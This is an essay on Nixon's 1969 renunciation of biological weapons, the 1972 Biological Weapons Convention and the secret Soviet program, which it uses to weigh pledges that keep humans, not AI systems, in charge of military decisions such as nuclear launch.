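# Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons, the secret Soviet program, and pledges to keep humans in military command

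## The American renunciation, the 1972 treaty and the secret Soviet program

Biological weapons are living microorganisms that a state uses to cause disease in people, animals or crops as an act of war. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving them up, without asking any other country to go first. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and other states signed a treaty banning such weapons. At about the same time the Soviet leadership decided to enlarge its own secret program, which became the largest that any country has run. Moscow did not admit to it until 1992. The United States kept its promise while the Soviet Union broke the treaty, and neither country could see much of what happened in the other's laboratories. States that now promise to keep humans, and not AI systems, in charge of certain military decisions have a similar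 difficulty checking whether their rivals comply.

### The American program and its end

According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the United States set up its biological weapons program in 1943 and at first ran it jointly with Britain and Canada. By 1969 the program had three main sites. The research laboratories were at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the Army held open-air tests at Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert and produced and stored weapons at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. The United States had not joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, because the Senate had never approved it. Senior officials had rarely looked closely at the program, but soon after taking office Nixon ordered the first full review of the subject in more than fifteen years. The review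 took over six months and involved the State and Defense departments, the intelligence agencies and outside scientists.

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) publicly renounced biological weapons that "either kill or incapacitate", without waiting for other states to do the same. He limited future American work to defense, such as immunization, and told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks. He also backed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then, and asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol. He gave up much less on chemical weapons, pledging that the United States would not use them first. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a scholarly review from December 2025, his reasons were partly military and partly political, at a time when the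 United States was being criticized for using tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. In the written version of his remarks, *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Nixon added that the decision would not leave the country "vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who does not observe these rational restraints", since American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programs.

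The announcement left out toxins, the nonliving poisons that organisms produce, but Nixon renounced those too in February 1970. It also relied on a distinction between offensive and defensive research that was less sharp than it sounded. Offensive research aims at usable weapons, and defensive research at vaccines, detection and protection, but much of the laboratory work can look the same because protecting soldiers against a disease weapon requires knowing what it would do. The administration knew this. On the day of the announcement, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent the agencies a top-secret order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which confined the program to defensive purposes but still allowed research into "those offensive aspects" that scientists needed to understand to plan a defense. The exception was reasonable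 and probably unavoidable, but a Soviet analyst who learned of work done under it would have had trouble telling it from cheating.

The Army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities to other uses, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 written testimony for the US House of Representatives. Zilinskas adds that American and foreign journalists watched the disposal.

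### What the treaty bans

Earlier arms-control talks had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union at first opposed. Moscow changed its position in 1971, and the two superpowers settled the final text between them. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. The Soviet Union signed that year and ratified in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. The treaty named the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain to receive other countries' ratifications.

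The main prohibitions are short. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations' disarmament office, sets them out article by article:

- Under Article I, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons.
- Under Article II, they must destroy the weapons they have or divert them to peaceful purposes.
- Under Article III, they may not transfer them.

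The Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of these weapons, so a state could belong to it and still keep an arsenal. The Convention banned the arsenals themselves, and it covers toxins as well as living organisms.

The treaty bans organisms and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, along with the means of delivering them. A government may therefore keep a dangerous organism to make a vaccine against it. To judge whether a laboratory is breaking the treaty, one has to know what its work is for and how much material it holds, as well as which organisms it keeps.

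According to Leitenberg, the American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's provision for on-site verification and its ban on research. Verification means the agreed methods, such as inspections or data exchange, that states use to check that others keep a promise. The parties were left to consult one another if a problem arose.

The Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, the date given by UNODA and the 2025 review, though Leitenberg gives 27 March. The treaty gave members nine months to get rid of whatever they still held. In January 1976 the heads of all American federal departments and agencies certified to the president that they were in full compliance.

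### The Soviet program from 1928 to 1971

The Soviet program began before the American one, so it was not prompted by an American example. In the wars of the early twentieth century, typhus and other diseases had killed or sickened more Russian soldiers than weapons had killed or wounded, and the new Red Army took an early interest in both preventing disease and using it as a weapon. In 1928, Zilinskas writes, the head of the army's chemical agency, Yakov Fishman, reported to his superiors that biological warfare was feasible, and the Revolutionary Military Council issued a secret decree ordering an offensive and a defensive program. The two ran side by side from then on, often in the same institutes. Leitenberg remarks that no other country had such a program in 1928, and that neither Germany nor the United States was then an enemy.

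Moscow publicly maintained that it wanted only to defend itself, but in February 1938 the defense commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, declared that the country was "fully prepared" to respond in kind to an attack with poison gas and bacteriological weapons. The civilian leaders in the Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion. During the Second World War, the institutes seem to have worked mostly on protecting soldiers and draft animals from natural disease. Offensive work picked up again in the late 1940s, after Soviet troops captured staff of the Japanese biological warfare program in Manchuria and Moscow learned of the joint American, British and Canadian effort. The Defense Ministry then added two large institutes, at Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk.

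Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the Soviet program's civilian branch, recalled that by the late 1960s it was so unproductive that the military command thought about ending it. Many officers believed that nuclear weapons had made it pointless. A secret party and government decree of August 1967 is some evidence against this account, because it called for preparations to match an American chemical and biological program. But the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, who described the decree, could find only an index reference to it in the Central Committee's files. Within a few years, the leadership had decided to expand the program rather than close it.

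### The expansion and the founding of Biopreparat

Sources disagree on when the Soviet Union made this decision. Leitenberg puts it "precisely at the end of 1971", when the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion. Zilinskas places it between 1969 and 1971. He also describes a top-secret edict of 1971 that gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the program after the treaty was signed. A second edict, in 1974, dealt with biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. A Moscow institute director whom Zilinskas quotes dates the first of the governing decrees to 1973. *Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry*, a 1998 reference page by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same year for the decree creating Biopreparat. The administrative order that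 formally set up the organisation is dated 24 April 1974.

These dates can mostly be reconciled, because a government may approve a program one year, issue the decrees that fund it over the next two, and only then register the body that will run it. On that reading, the Soviet leadership made the decision by the end of 1971 and had Biopreparat in place by 1974. This is still a reconstruction, since the Soviet documents on the decision remain classified. What outsiders know comes largely from scientists who defected or later gave interviews, and none of them had clearance to learn how the top leadership decided. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the program together in 2012, so where they agree they should count as one source.

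More is known about the program's structure than about the decision behind it. Leitenberg divides the program after 1972 into four main parts: the facilities under each of three ministries (Defense, Agriculture and Health) and Biopreparat. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large military test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The General Staff's new Fifteenth Directorate oversaw the work for the military. Biopreparat formally reported to the civilian agency for the microbiological industry, but the Defense Ministry funded it and a lieutenant general ran it. Estimates of its staff range from 30,000 to 40,000. Many of its sites also did real civilian work, which made its civilian cover convincing.

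Much of the program's strength lay in standby production capacity, meaning plants that a state keeps ready to make weapons when ordered so that it needs few or no stocks in peacetime. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such plants, which could have begun large-scale production within a year of an order. Soviet officials understood the value of this capacity. Politburo documents record a proposal, made in discussions that began in November 1986, to destroy the existing stockpiles and keep the rest of the program. The Soviet Union could then have shown visitors empty storehouses and still been able to rearm.

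FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an account of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, describes the program as by far the largest and most sophisticated that any nation has undertaken. Leitenberg dates the violation from 1975, when the Convention took effect, which gives 17 years until the program's official end in 1992. Zilinskas writes of more than 20 years, which is right only if one counts from the original decision, made before the treaty existed. The shorter figure is the better legal measure, but the longer one has some merit as a measure of Soviet good faith, since the government that signed in April 1972 had apparently approved the program's expansion a few months earlier.

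### The admission of 1992

In 1989 a senior scientist defected to Britain and gave Western governments their first detailed inside account of the Soviet program. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it for more than a year without success. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, publicly admitted that the program had existed and had violated the Convention, and on 11 April he decreed an end to offensive research. That September his deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said that banned activities had gone on "from 1946 until March 1992", according to an Associated Press report published in The Independent as *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. Historians date the program's start to 1928, 18 years earlier than he did.

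Leitenberg writes that Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officers who had run the program but did not, and that in 2014 it was still unknown whether the program had ever fully shut down. The three main Defense Ministry laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders. Russian officials have since withdrawn the admission that the program existed, and now say the Soviet Union never had an offensive program.

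### Why the episode serves as a precedent

The United States kept its promise, but the Soviet side doubted this, or at least professed to. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had briefed them that the American program was continuing. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty but kept its own program, and for years Western governments could not prove it. Honest and dishonest promises looked much alike from abroad because distinguishability was low, meaning that outsiders could not easily tell the banned use of the technology from its permitted uses.

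The chronology does not establish that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program to take advantage of American disarmament. The program was already 41 years old when Nixon announced the renunciation. If the decision to expand it fell early in Zilinskas's window, it came before the announcement and cannot have been a response to it. If the decision came at the end of 1971, as Leitenberg has it, Soviet leaders had had two years to take Nixon's decision into account, but that does not show that it influenced them.

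The newer promises concern delegation, which means letting an AI system make a military decision, either formally or because the humans in charge approve whatever it recommends. In a human-judgment pledge, a state promises that humans will make specified military decisions, such as the decision to use nuclear weapons. As with biological weapons, a rival may be unable to tell whether the state is keeping its promise. A state considering such a pledge could draw different lessons from the biological case. Perhaps Nixon was right to renounce the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Perhaps it is dangerous for a state to accept limits that it cannot hold a rival to. Or perhaps the treaty was at fault, and inspections would have made the same promise a sound one.

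## The view that renunciation was right whatever the Soviet Union did

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, began advising the American government on biological weapons in 1963 and became one of the main critics of its program. In PBS's *Dr. Matthew Meselson*, an interview he gave after Moscow admitted to its secret program, he called Nixon's renunciation "the only proper decision that could be made". The Soviet violation had not changed his mind, because his reasons for giving up the weapons had never depended on what the Soviet Union did.

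Meselson's argument compares two cases. If the Soviet Union keeps its promise, the United States faces no Soviet biological attack, and its own biological weapons are an expense and a bad example. If the Soviet Union cheats, the United States might suffer a biological attack, but it would respond with nuclear weapons, so its own biological weapons would still add nothing and set a bad example. Game theorists would call renunciation a dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the other side does, though the term is not Meselson's.

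*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes biological weapons as a less familiar but equally dangerous part of the superpower competition, and states that both the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced capabilities by the late 1960s. Anyone who defends the renunciation therefore has to explain why a country should give up a powerful weapon that its main enemy also has.

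### Meselson's argument about cheap weapons

The new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired Meselson for the summer of 1963 to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he knew nothing about the subject. His boss let him switch to something closer to his own field. When he visited Fort Detrick, a colonel showed him a tall building with false windows and told him that the Army made anthrax there. Meselson asked why, and the colonel said that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

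The colonel meant this as a point in the weapon's favor, but Meselson thought it was the best reason to stop. He argued that the United States gained from strategic weapons staying expensive, because it could afford nuclear weapons and hardly anyone else could. Developing a cheap substitute, which he compared to a hydrogen bomb that cost a dollar, would give away that advantage.

Biological weapons were cheap only in comparison with nuclear weapons, which took far more effort to build. Meselson told PBS that the American biological program had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and employed thousands of technical staff, and that no country had succeeded without a massive effort. Still, many more countries could have managed such a program than could have built nuclear weapons.

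As early as 1966, Meselson was arguing that American policy on chemical and biological weapons could only stimulate other countries to develop their own, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Meselson Says U.S. Policy Spurs Propagation of Biological Weaponry* (1966). He thought American work also encouraged them because the United States was a fairly open country, where anyone could read books and articles about the program, and because it could hardly ask other governments to stop doing what it was doing itself.

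This argument is weaker about the knowledge an American program would spread than about the example it would set. In the State Department's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, a declassified paper from October 1969, White House staff wrote that virtually any industrial nation could produce biological agents. If so, American research gave those countries little knowledge they lacked. But the staff also wrote that no nation was known to regard the weapons as vital, or even important, to its security. A large American program could have persuaded other countries to want weapons they were already able to make. Meselson made much the same point to Statecraft at age 94, saying that the rate-limiting step is somebody's decision to have the weapons.

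It is hard to know how many programs the renunciation prevented. Meselson believes that many countries would have had vigorous ones if the United States had not stopped. Tucker also thinks this likely in *Biological warfare*, his review of Ed Regis's history *The Biology of Doom* for *Issues in Science and Technology*, and he credits the renunciation with the quick negotiation of the 1972 treaty. But neither names a country that held back because of Nixon, and Meselson concedes that some went ahead anyway. The argument that renunciation would limit proliferation is plausible, and it gave the United States a good reason to act on the information it had in 1969, but it is much less certain that renunciation did limit proliferation.

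### The policy review of 1969

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, set the review in motion on 30 April 1969, when he wrote to Kissinger recommending an immediate study of chemical and biological warfare. He expected criticism of the programs to grow. Wampler (2001) published this memorandum, with many of the others from the review, in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. That same morning, Meselson briefed senators in a closed session. Senator William Fulbright opened by saying that the committee had met "to be educated" by Meselson, according to the transcript, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). There is no sign that the hearing prompted Laird's memorandum, but he had good reason to expect trouble from Congress.

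Kissinger agreed on 9 May and ordered the study on 28 May, in National Security Study Memorandum 59. He sent the memorandum to the State and Defense departments, the CIA, the president's science adviser and the arms control agency. They were to report on the threat from other countries, the military uses of the weapons, the difference between lethal and non-lethal agents, and whether the United States should join the Geneva Protocol. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group would combine their answers.

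The Pentagon held up the work. Laird had asked for a contribution that covered the views of every interested part of his department, but the department produced two papers that contradicted each other. Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the official documents. Production of biological agents had stopped on 15 August. The Army normally replenished its stocks each year because the agents decay, so the arsenal was already running down while officials argued over whether to keep it.

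Scientists wanted a much more complete renunciation. Over the summer, the President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy its stocks and never replace them. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged Kissinger to accept these recommendations on 22 October. According to Wampler, DuBridge also wanted any such decision widely publicized, to overcome the "skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" that years of inconsistent policy had created.

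Kissinger was hearing the same thing from outside the government. On 25 July Meselson co-chaired a conference of 29 scientists, lawyers and arms-control specialists near Harvard, and a month later the president of the Salk Institute sent Kissinger an account of it (Slater 1969). The participants thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. They were also very interested in a proposal from James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, for a unilateral American ban that would leave the country free to answer a biological attack by any other means. This is close to what Nixon announced in November, except that Wiggins would have banned research as well. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff was on the list of participants and later briefed Kissinger for the main interagency meeting.

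That meeting took place on 30 October. According to the minutes at the Nixon Library (2019), Kissinger asked the group to reduce 11 separate issues to three: biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol with its bearing on tear gas and herbicides. The State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* set out the choices on biological weapons:

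- The United States could keep a full capability, including lethal agents, to deter an attack, retaliate against one or strike first.
- It could keep only incapacitating agents, which would be useful mainly for striking first at an unsophisticated enemy.
- It could keep only research, either for both offense and defense or for defense alone.

Laird's office recommended doing only defensive research. Every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), who wanted to keep an offensive capability. The White House staff thought that a full capability would do "unacceptable" political damage and bring no military advantage to offset it.

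Kissinger's notes for the group complicate the case, because they included the point that with a research base and the existing plant in readiness, the United States could move quickly to produce agents for offensive use. The Soviet program also relied on standby production capacity. In October 1969, then, part of the appeal of renunciation was that the country could reverse it. The staff saw that this might look insincere, and wrote that a defensive policy would be credible only if the government also made decisions about the Pine Bluff plant, the existing stocks and the openness of Fort Detrick. The Army gave up most of the standby capacity when it later converted its facilities, and the United States then had to rely on the argument that it did not need the weapons.

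The interagency committee submitted its report of about fifty pages on 10 November. A week later, its chairman, Ronald Spiers, advised Secretary of State William Rogers to support Laird's position. The National Security Council met on 18 November and spent most of its time on chemical weapons, which suggests that the question of biological weapons was nearly settled. Nixon made his announcement the following week.

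### Whether the weapons worked

Meselson's account of the weapons seems to conflict with the review's. The White House staff found that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Meselson told PBS it is "a myth" that Americans had thought the weapons ineffective. He said that nobody he knew who was familiar with the program doubted the weapons could kill people, and that the Army's large animal tests in the Pacific in 1968 had gone very well.

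The staff paper that found little military use for the weapons also warned that a clandestine attack could kill large parts of the American population. Both statements are true. The weapons could kill on a large scale, but the staff judged their effects hard to predict and confine. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would already have caused the destruction. Retaliation with disease would also be slow, because the United States would first have to notice the attack, then strike back, and then wait for people to fall ill. Meselson said much the same to a Senate subcommittee in May 1970. In *Tear Gas in Vietnam and the Return of Poison Gas*, he said the country had "no need for germ weapons" and that no one had been able to think of a situation in which they would make sense.

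Nixon put it more bluntly to William Safire, the speechwriter who drafted the renunciation. In *Iraqi Germs Cannot Be Ignored*, Safire recalled Nixon saying that the United States would never use the germs, so they deterred nobody, and that "if somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em". Safire wrote this some 25 years later and got the year of the decision wrong, but the remark fits the documents.

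The nuclear deterrent does leave a gap. A nuclear threat deters only an attacker who expects to be identified, and the staff thought the United States would probably fail to detect or trace a clandestine biological attack, the most frightening possibility. The staff could suggest only public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. The case for renunciation survives this objection because American biological weapons would have been no better at deterring such an attack.

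Tucker is harder on Nixon's public explanation, which cited "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and global epidemics. He calls these reasons "demonstrably false", since field trials had shown the agents to be fairly predictable and none of those in the American arsenal spread from person to person. He suspects that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that biological weapons were not worth the trouble. Meselson calls the story that they are ineffective a good myth, because people who believe it have less reason to build them. Nixon may have been sincere, since his own staff had described the weapons as unreliable. But the argument for renouncing them also applies if they worked well, because the United States then had even more reason not to show other countries how useful they could be.

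### Nixon's political reasons

Tucker suggests in Issues in Science and Technology that renouncing biological weapons let Nixon deflect some criticism over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam while keeping the option to modernize the chemical arsenal, which mattered more to the Pentagon.

The secret order of 25 November fits this reading. In it, the National Security Council kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides from the American promise not to use chemical weapons first. It also told the State Department to prepare a statement that the Geneva Protocol did not forbid either. Officials were to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and refer instead to a Chemical Warfare Program and a Biological Research Program. This separation, which Laird had wanted since the summer, would make public disgust at biological weapons less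 likely to spread to chemical weapons.

Nixon also wanted the credit. Wampler writes that Nixon arranged the announcement to get as much favorable publicity as he could and to portray himself as a peacemaker. The next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it. Kissinger had discussed the politics with Meselson by telephone on the evening of the announcement. According to notes of the call, filed with Slater's letter in Meselson's papers, Kissinger said the White House had worked quietly, which made it hard for anyone to mobilize objections. He also complained that liberals would criticize the administration for not going further.

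These motives suggest that the military argument would not have been enough on its own, though they do not make it wrong. Meselson had been making his case inside the government since 1963. He recalls that when the head of the arms control agency passed the matter to the Johnson White House, the reply was that the president's staff were too busy. The same argument succeeded in 1969, when Meselson's friend Kissinger was national security adviser and Nixon needed something to show critics of the war. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, so nobody can say how much each reason mattered.

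### Giving up a weapon of little value

Regis, whose book Tucker reviewed, thinks the renunciation was a mistake. He calls it naive and "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviet Union and others kept their programs. Tucker finds this too harsh. Regis's judgment also assumes that Nixon's main aim was to make Moscow stop. If the aim was to get rid of a weapon that did the United States more harm than good, Soviet cheating did not defeat that aim.

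A more serious objection is that Nixon gave up a weapon of marginal value. His decision therefore does not show that states can safely renounce weapons they value.

The review supports this objection, because the same officials considered chemical weapons in the same weeks and kept them. According to the State Department paper, Soviet forces in Europe were better prepared for chemical war than American ones. If the Soviet Union attacked with gas, an American reply in kind would force Soviet troops to fight in masks and heavy clothing too. Biological weapons had no comparable use. Some officials argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a gas attack as well, but this argument, which had prevailed on biological weapons, was not decisive for a weapon with a separate military use. Even the conference that Meselson co-chaired accepted that a limited chemical deterrent might be reasonable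 while the Soviet Union had a stockpile.

The biological case therefore shows that a government can be wrong about which weapons it needs, but not that a state should give up a weapon it does need. The American program was 26 years old, its tests had succeeded and the Joint Chiefs still wanted it. Officials concluded that the weapons were marginal only after they had to consider, during the review, what the country would do with them. If Meselson is right about proliferation, the weapons were worse than marginal, because other countries were learning from them how to threaten the United States.

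Before promising to give up any weapon, a government can ask whether it would still want to do so if it learned the next day that its rival was cheating. In 1969 the American answer was yes for biological weapons and no for chemical ones.

### Why suspicion of Soviet cheating did not reopen the decision

American officials later had good reason to suspect Moscow, especially after anthrax escaped from the Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the United States did not go back to making biological weapons. One explanation is that the 1969 review had never assumed that the Soviet Union would behave well. The staff had described intelligence on foreign programs as "necessarily very limited" and had treated Soviet use of biological weapons in a nuclear war as a credible, if tenuous, threat. Evidence of a Soviet program made that threat more credible, but it did not make American biological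 weapons useful. It was a reason to spend more on vaccines, detection and intelligence, all of which Nixon had kept.

In 1975 a Senate inquiry found that the CIA had violated Nixon's ban by keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins. Wampler connects the agency's biological weapons work with plots to assassinate foreign leaders. Nothing in his account suggests that the CIA was trying to match the Soviet Union.

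Practical and legal obstacles, as well as the reasoning of 1969, held the decision in place. The Army had destroyed its stocks and converted its plants, and after 1975 a new program would have broken a treaty. These obstacles might have preserved the renunciation even if the original argument had been poor. The record is consistent with the view that Soviet cheating gave the United States no reason to rearm, but it does not prove that this is why the United States held back.

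### The same argument applied to AI

Meselson and Tucker wrote about biological weapons, so applying their reasoning to AI is an inference. By that reasoning, a state should keep humans in charge of certain military decisions because delegating them to AI endangers the state itself. An AI system that misreads a warning of attack could start a war that its own government did not want, whether or not an officer formally approved its advice, and that state would be among the first to suffer.

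On this view, a state has reason to keep a pledge that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, even if its rival secretly breaks the same pledge. A rival that hands this decision to an AI system makes accidental war more likely. If the state does the same, it adds a second system that can make the same kind of mistake, without correcting the first.

Meselson's point about cheap weapons may also apply to AI command. If a leading military put an AI system in command and appeared to trust it, other governments would have a reason to want one. Software is also much easier to copy than a missile force. But if many countries can already build such systems, the leading military's example would matter more than its know-how, as it did with biological weapons.

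This argument does not extend to capabilities whose value depends on what a rival can do, as the value of American chemical weapons depended on Soviet ones. AI control of missile defenses would be such a capability if an attack would arrive faster than people could respond. A state facing that threat might promise to keep humans in command only if its rival did the same. Whether a state could do without AI judgment would depend on the task. The decision to launch nuclear weapons is a better candidate for an unconditional pledge, at least for a state whose forces could survive a first strike. Its leaders could wait, check the warning and still retaliate, so a rival's faster system would not force them to delegate.

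## The view that restraint a rival cannot be held to is dangerous

When Nixon's National Security Council met on 18 November 1969, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was the only person who argued for keeping biological weapons. His remarks on the subject take up only a few lines of the minutes, which are reprinted in full in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014). He still raised most of the worries that critics of unverifiable promises have had since.

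### The Joint Chiefs' case

Wheeler told Nixon that the weapons were mainly valuable as a deterrent. An enemy who expected a reply in kind would be less likely to attack, and if one attacked anyway, the United States would have a modest ability to retaliate. Without the weapons, it would have to respond with a massive conventional attack or with nuclear weapons, which risked a nuclear war. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer and then director of an Air Force center on unconventional weapons, similarly writes in his introduction that chemical and biological weapons offered a buffer between conventional and nuclear war.

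Wheeler also thought the program was cheap. Agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, and four-fifths of the program was research, development and testing. The plant at Pine Bluff could begin production in 30 days, but if the Army closed it, reopening it would take two to three years. Nobody could say how large the threat was. "We don't know what the Soviets have, but they are interested," Wheeler said. A paper prepared for a briefing by Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, described American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions as "very limited".

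This is a reasonable argument for insurance. A small yearly payment would protect the country against misjudging a threat it could not measure, a mistake that would take years to correct.

This view is weakest on whether keeping biological weapons would have deterred a biological attack. Wheeler's historical evidence for deterrence in kind came from chemical weapons. He said that no country had ever started using gas against an enemy that also had it, and that Italy and Egypt had used it against people who could not retaliate. But gas works quickly on a battlefield, whereas Lee DuBridge, the science adviser, pointed out that a biological attack might take two weeks to show its effects and a reply another two. Laird said that biological weapons had no deterrent quality. The American stockpile was also small, and Wheeler himself measured it in pounds rather than tons.

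Wheeler softened his position later in the same meeting. He said the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and would like a minimal research program aimed at defense. Nixon announced something close to that a week later. The minutes record no reason for the change, but Wheeler may have been protecting the chemical arsenal.

He still worried about verification after he stopped defending the weapons, and others shared this worry. In a memorandum the day before the meeting, Kissinger told Nixon that the British draft treaty had no on-site verification. Some officials feared that any association with the draft would weaken American opposition to unverifiable terms in other negotiations. They worried about setting a precedent that might later apply to more important weapons.

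### The critics' argument from Soviet cheating

In the summer of 1983 Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, published an article called "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?" President Reagan's national security adviser recommended it to him that October, and the article survives with his memorandum in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Wallop later wrote a book, *The Arms Control Delusion* (1987), with Angelo Codevilla, who restated the case in *The Flaws of Arms Control*, a 2015 essay for the Hoover Institution. Both men drew most of their examples from nuclear missiles and from the years between the world wars. Their argument has four premises:

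1. Countries fight because they want incompatible things. Weapons are only a means of getting them.
2. A treaty limits the means and leaves the aims alone. Friendly countries therefore do not need one, and a hostile government that signs one will pursue the same aims by other means.
3. Democracies sign such treaties to escape the fear of war, while dictatorships use them to gain military strength.
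4. Democracies seldom act on a violation, even when they detect it.

Codevilla concludes from the first two that arms-control agreements are "either superfluous, or futile". The other two lead to a worse conclusion, because the agreement then restrains only the honest side. Codevilla quotes the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote that the disarmament movement was "tragically successful in disarming those that believed in disarmament".

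The fourth premise is crucial because if democracies reliably responded to cheating, they would lose little more from a broken treaty than the time it took to notice. Wallop and Codevilla both support this premise with "After Detection – What?", a 1961 article by the strategist Fred Iklé. A leader who announces a violation has to convince the public with evidence that the other government denies. He then has to propose something expensive and frightening to make up for the violation, and admit that a policy on which he staked his reputation has failed. Usually he is also in a negotiation he does not want to upset, and has an ally who would prefer him to wait. Wallop saw this happening with biological weapons. He complained that Senator Joseph Biden conceded that Moscow had violated the 1972 convention but still strongly supported a new missile treaty, and that some officials treated the published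 evidence as an embarrassment.

The biological case supports this argument better than most of the critics' other examples. Even the Stimson Center's *Crime and Punishment*, which accuses treaty opponents of inflating threats, says that the Soviet Union blatantly disregarded the convention. But it adds that intrusive monitoring later disproved other charges, about nuclear tests. Wallop had also believed those charges, and suggested that government geophysicists had adopted a more lenient way of measuring Soviet explosions because the old one gave unwelcome results. The critics were right about the biological violation, which was the hardest to see, but they were about as confident in the charges that proved false.

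The record is also less bleak than the fourth premise implies. In September 1983 the Senate voted 93 to 0 to ask Reagan for a report on Soviet cheating. David Sullivan, who had worked to get the cheating recognized, recalled in The Washington Times (2015) that Reagan soon delivered one. Years later, he wrote, Soviet leaders admitted the most important violations and mostly complied. This response was slow, and Moscow did not admit its biological violations until 1992.

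*Disinformation* (Epstein, 1982) goes further and argues that Soviet intelligence had helped bring about the renunciation itself. It describes two Soviet officials at the United Nations, code-named Fedora and Tophat, who were informants for the FBI. Epstein believed that the KGB controlled both of them. In 1969, relying on their reports, the FBI's director told Nixon that Moscow had discovered a large American lead in chemical and biological weapons and was about to start a crash program to catch up. An American halt might therefore preserve the lead. After Nixon's announcement, the two men reported that Moscow had abandoned the crash program.

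The minutes of the November meeting give this story little support. Nobody there based an argument on an American lead, and Wheeler said he was inclined to think that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical weapons. Nixon also destroyed the biological arsenal, which he would have been unlikely to do if he wanted to preserve an advantage. Epstein cited equipment captured in the 1973 Yom Kippur War as proof that the reports were false, but that evidence concerned chemical warfare. Tophat was Dmitri Polyakov, a military intelligence officer whom the Soviet Union executed in 1988 for spying for the United States.

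The general argument still has prominent defenders. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former deputy under secretary of defense, writes that Moscow cheated for advantage and exploited the American habit of complying, and he expects no better from China. Dodge (2026) is slightly milder, concluding that agreements will almost inevitably continue to disadvantage the West unless Washington appoints a "Red Team" to guard against the recurring faults in how it negotiates them.

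These writers all argue against agreements, but a country that gives up a weapon on its own does not rely on anyone else's promise. John Bolton, a former national security adviser and a determined opponent of arms-control treaties, accepts this distinction. In Bolton PAC's *Our enemies are proliferating, so we must adapt*, he writes that compliance with the 1972 biological weapons convention is almost impossible to verify, but he cites Nixon's decision as proof that the United States can give up undesirable weapons by itself. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* lists the convention, but not the 1969 renunciation, among the worst examples of arms control.

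On this reading, the critics' complaint about biological weapons is narrower than it seems. The Army was already destroying its stocks when the United States signed the treaty. By signing, the country gave up the legal freedom to reverse its renunciation, and perhaps some alertness, if the Soviet signature led officials to worry less.

### How much harm the violation did

Wallop thought the argument over which Soviet actions were technically violations was a distraction. He wanted to judge those actions by their effect on the military balance. That is a fair test, and by it the biological program was not the disaster for the United States that its size suggests.

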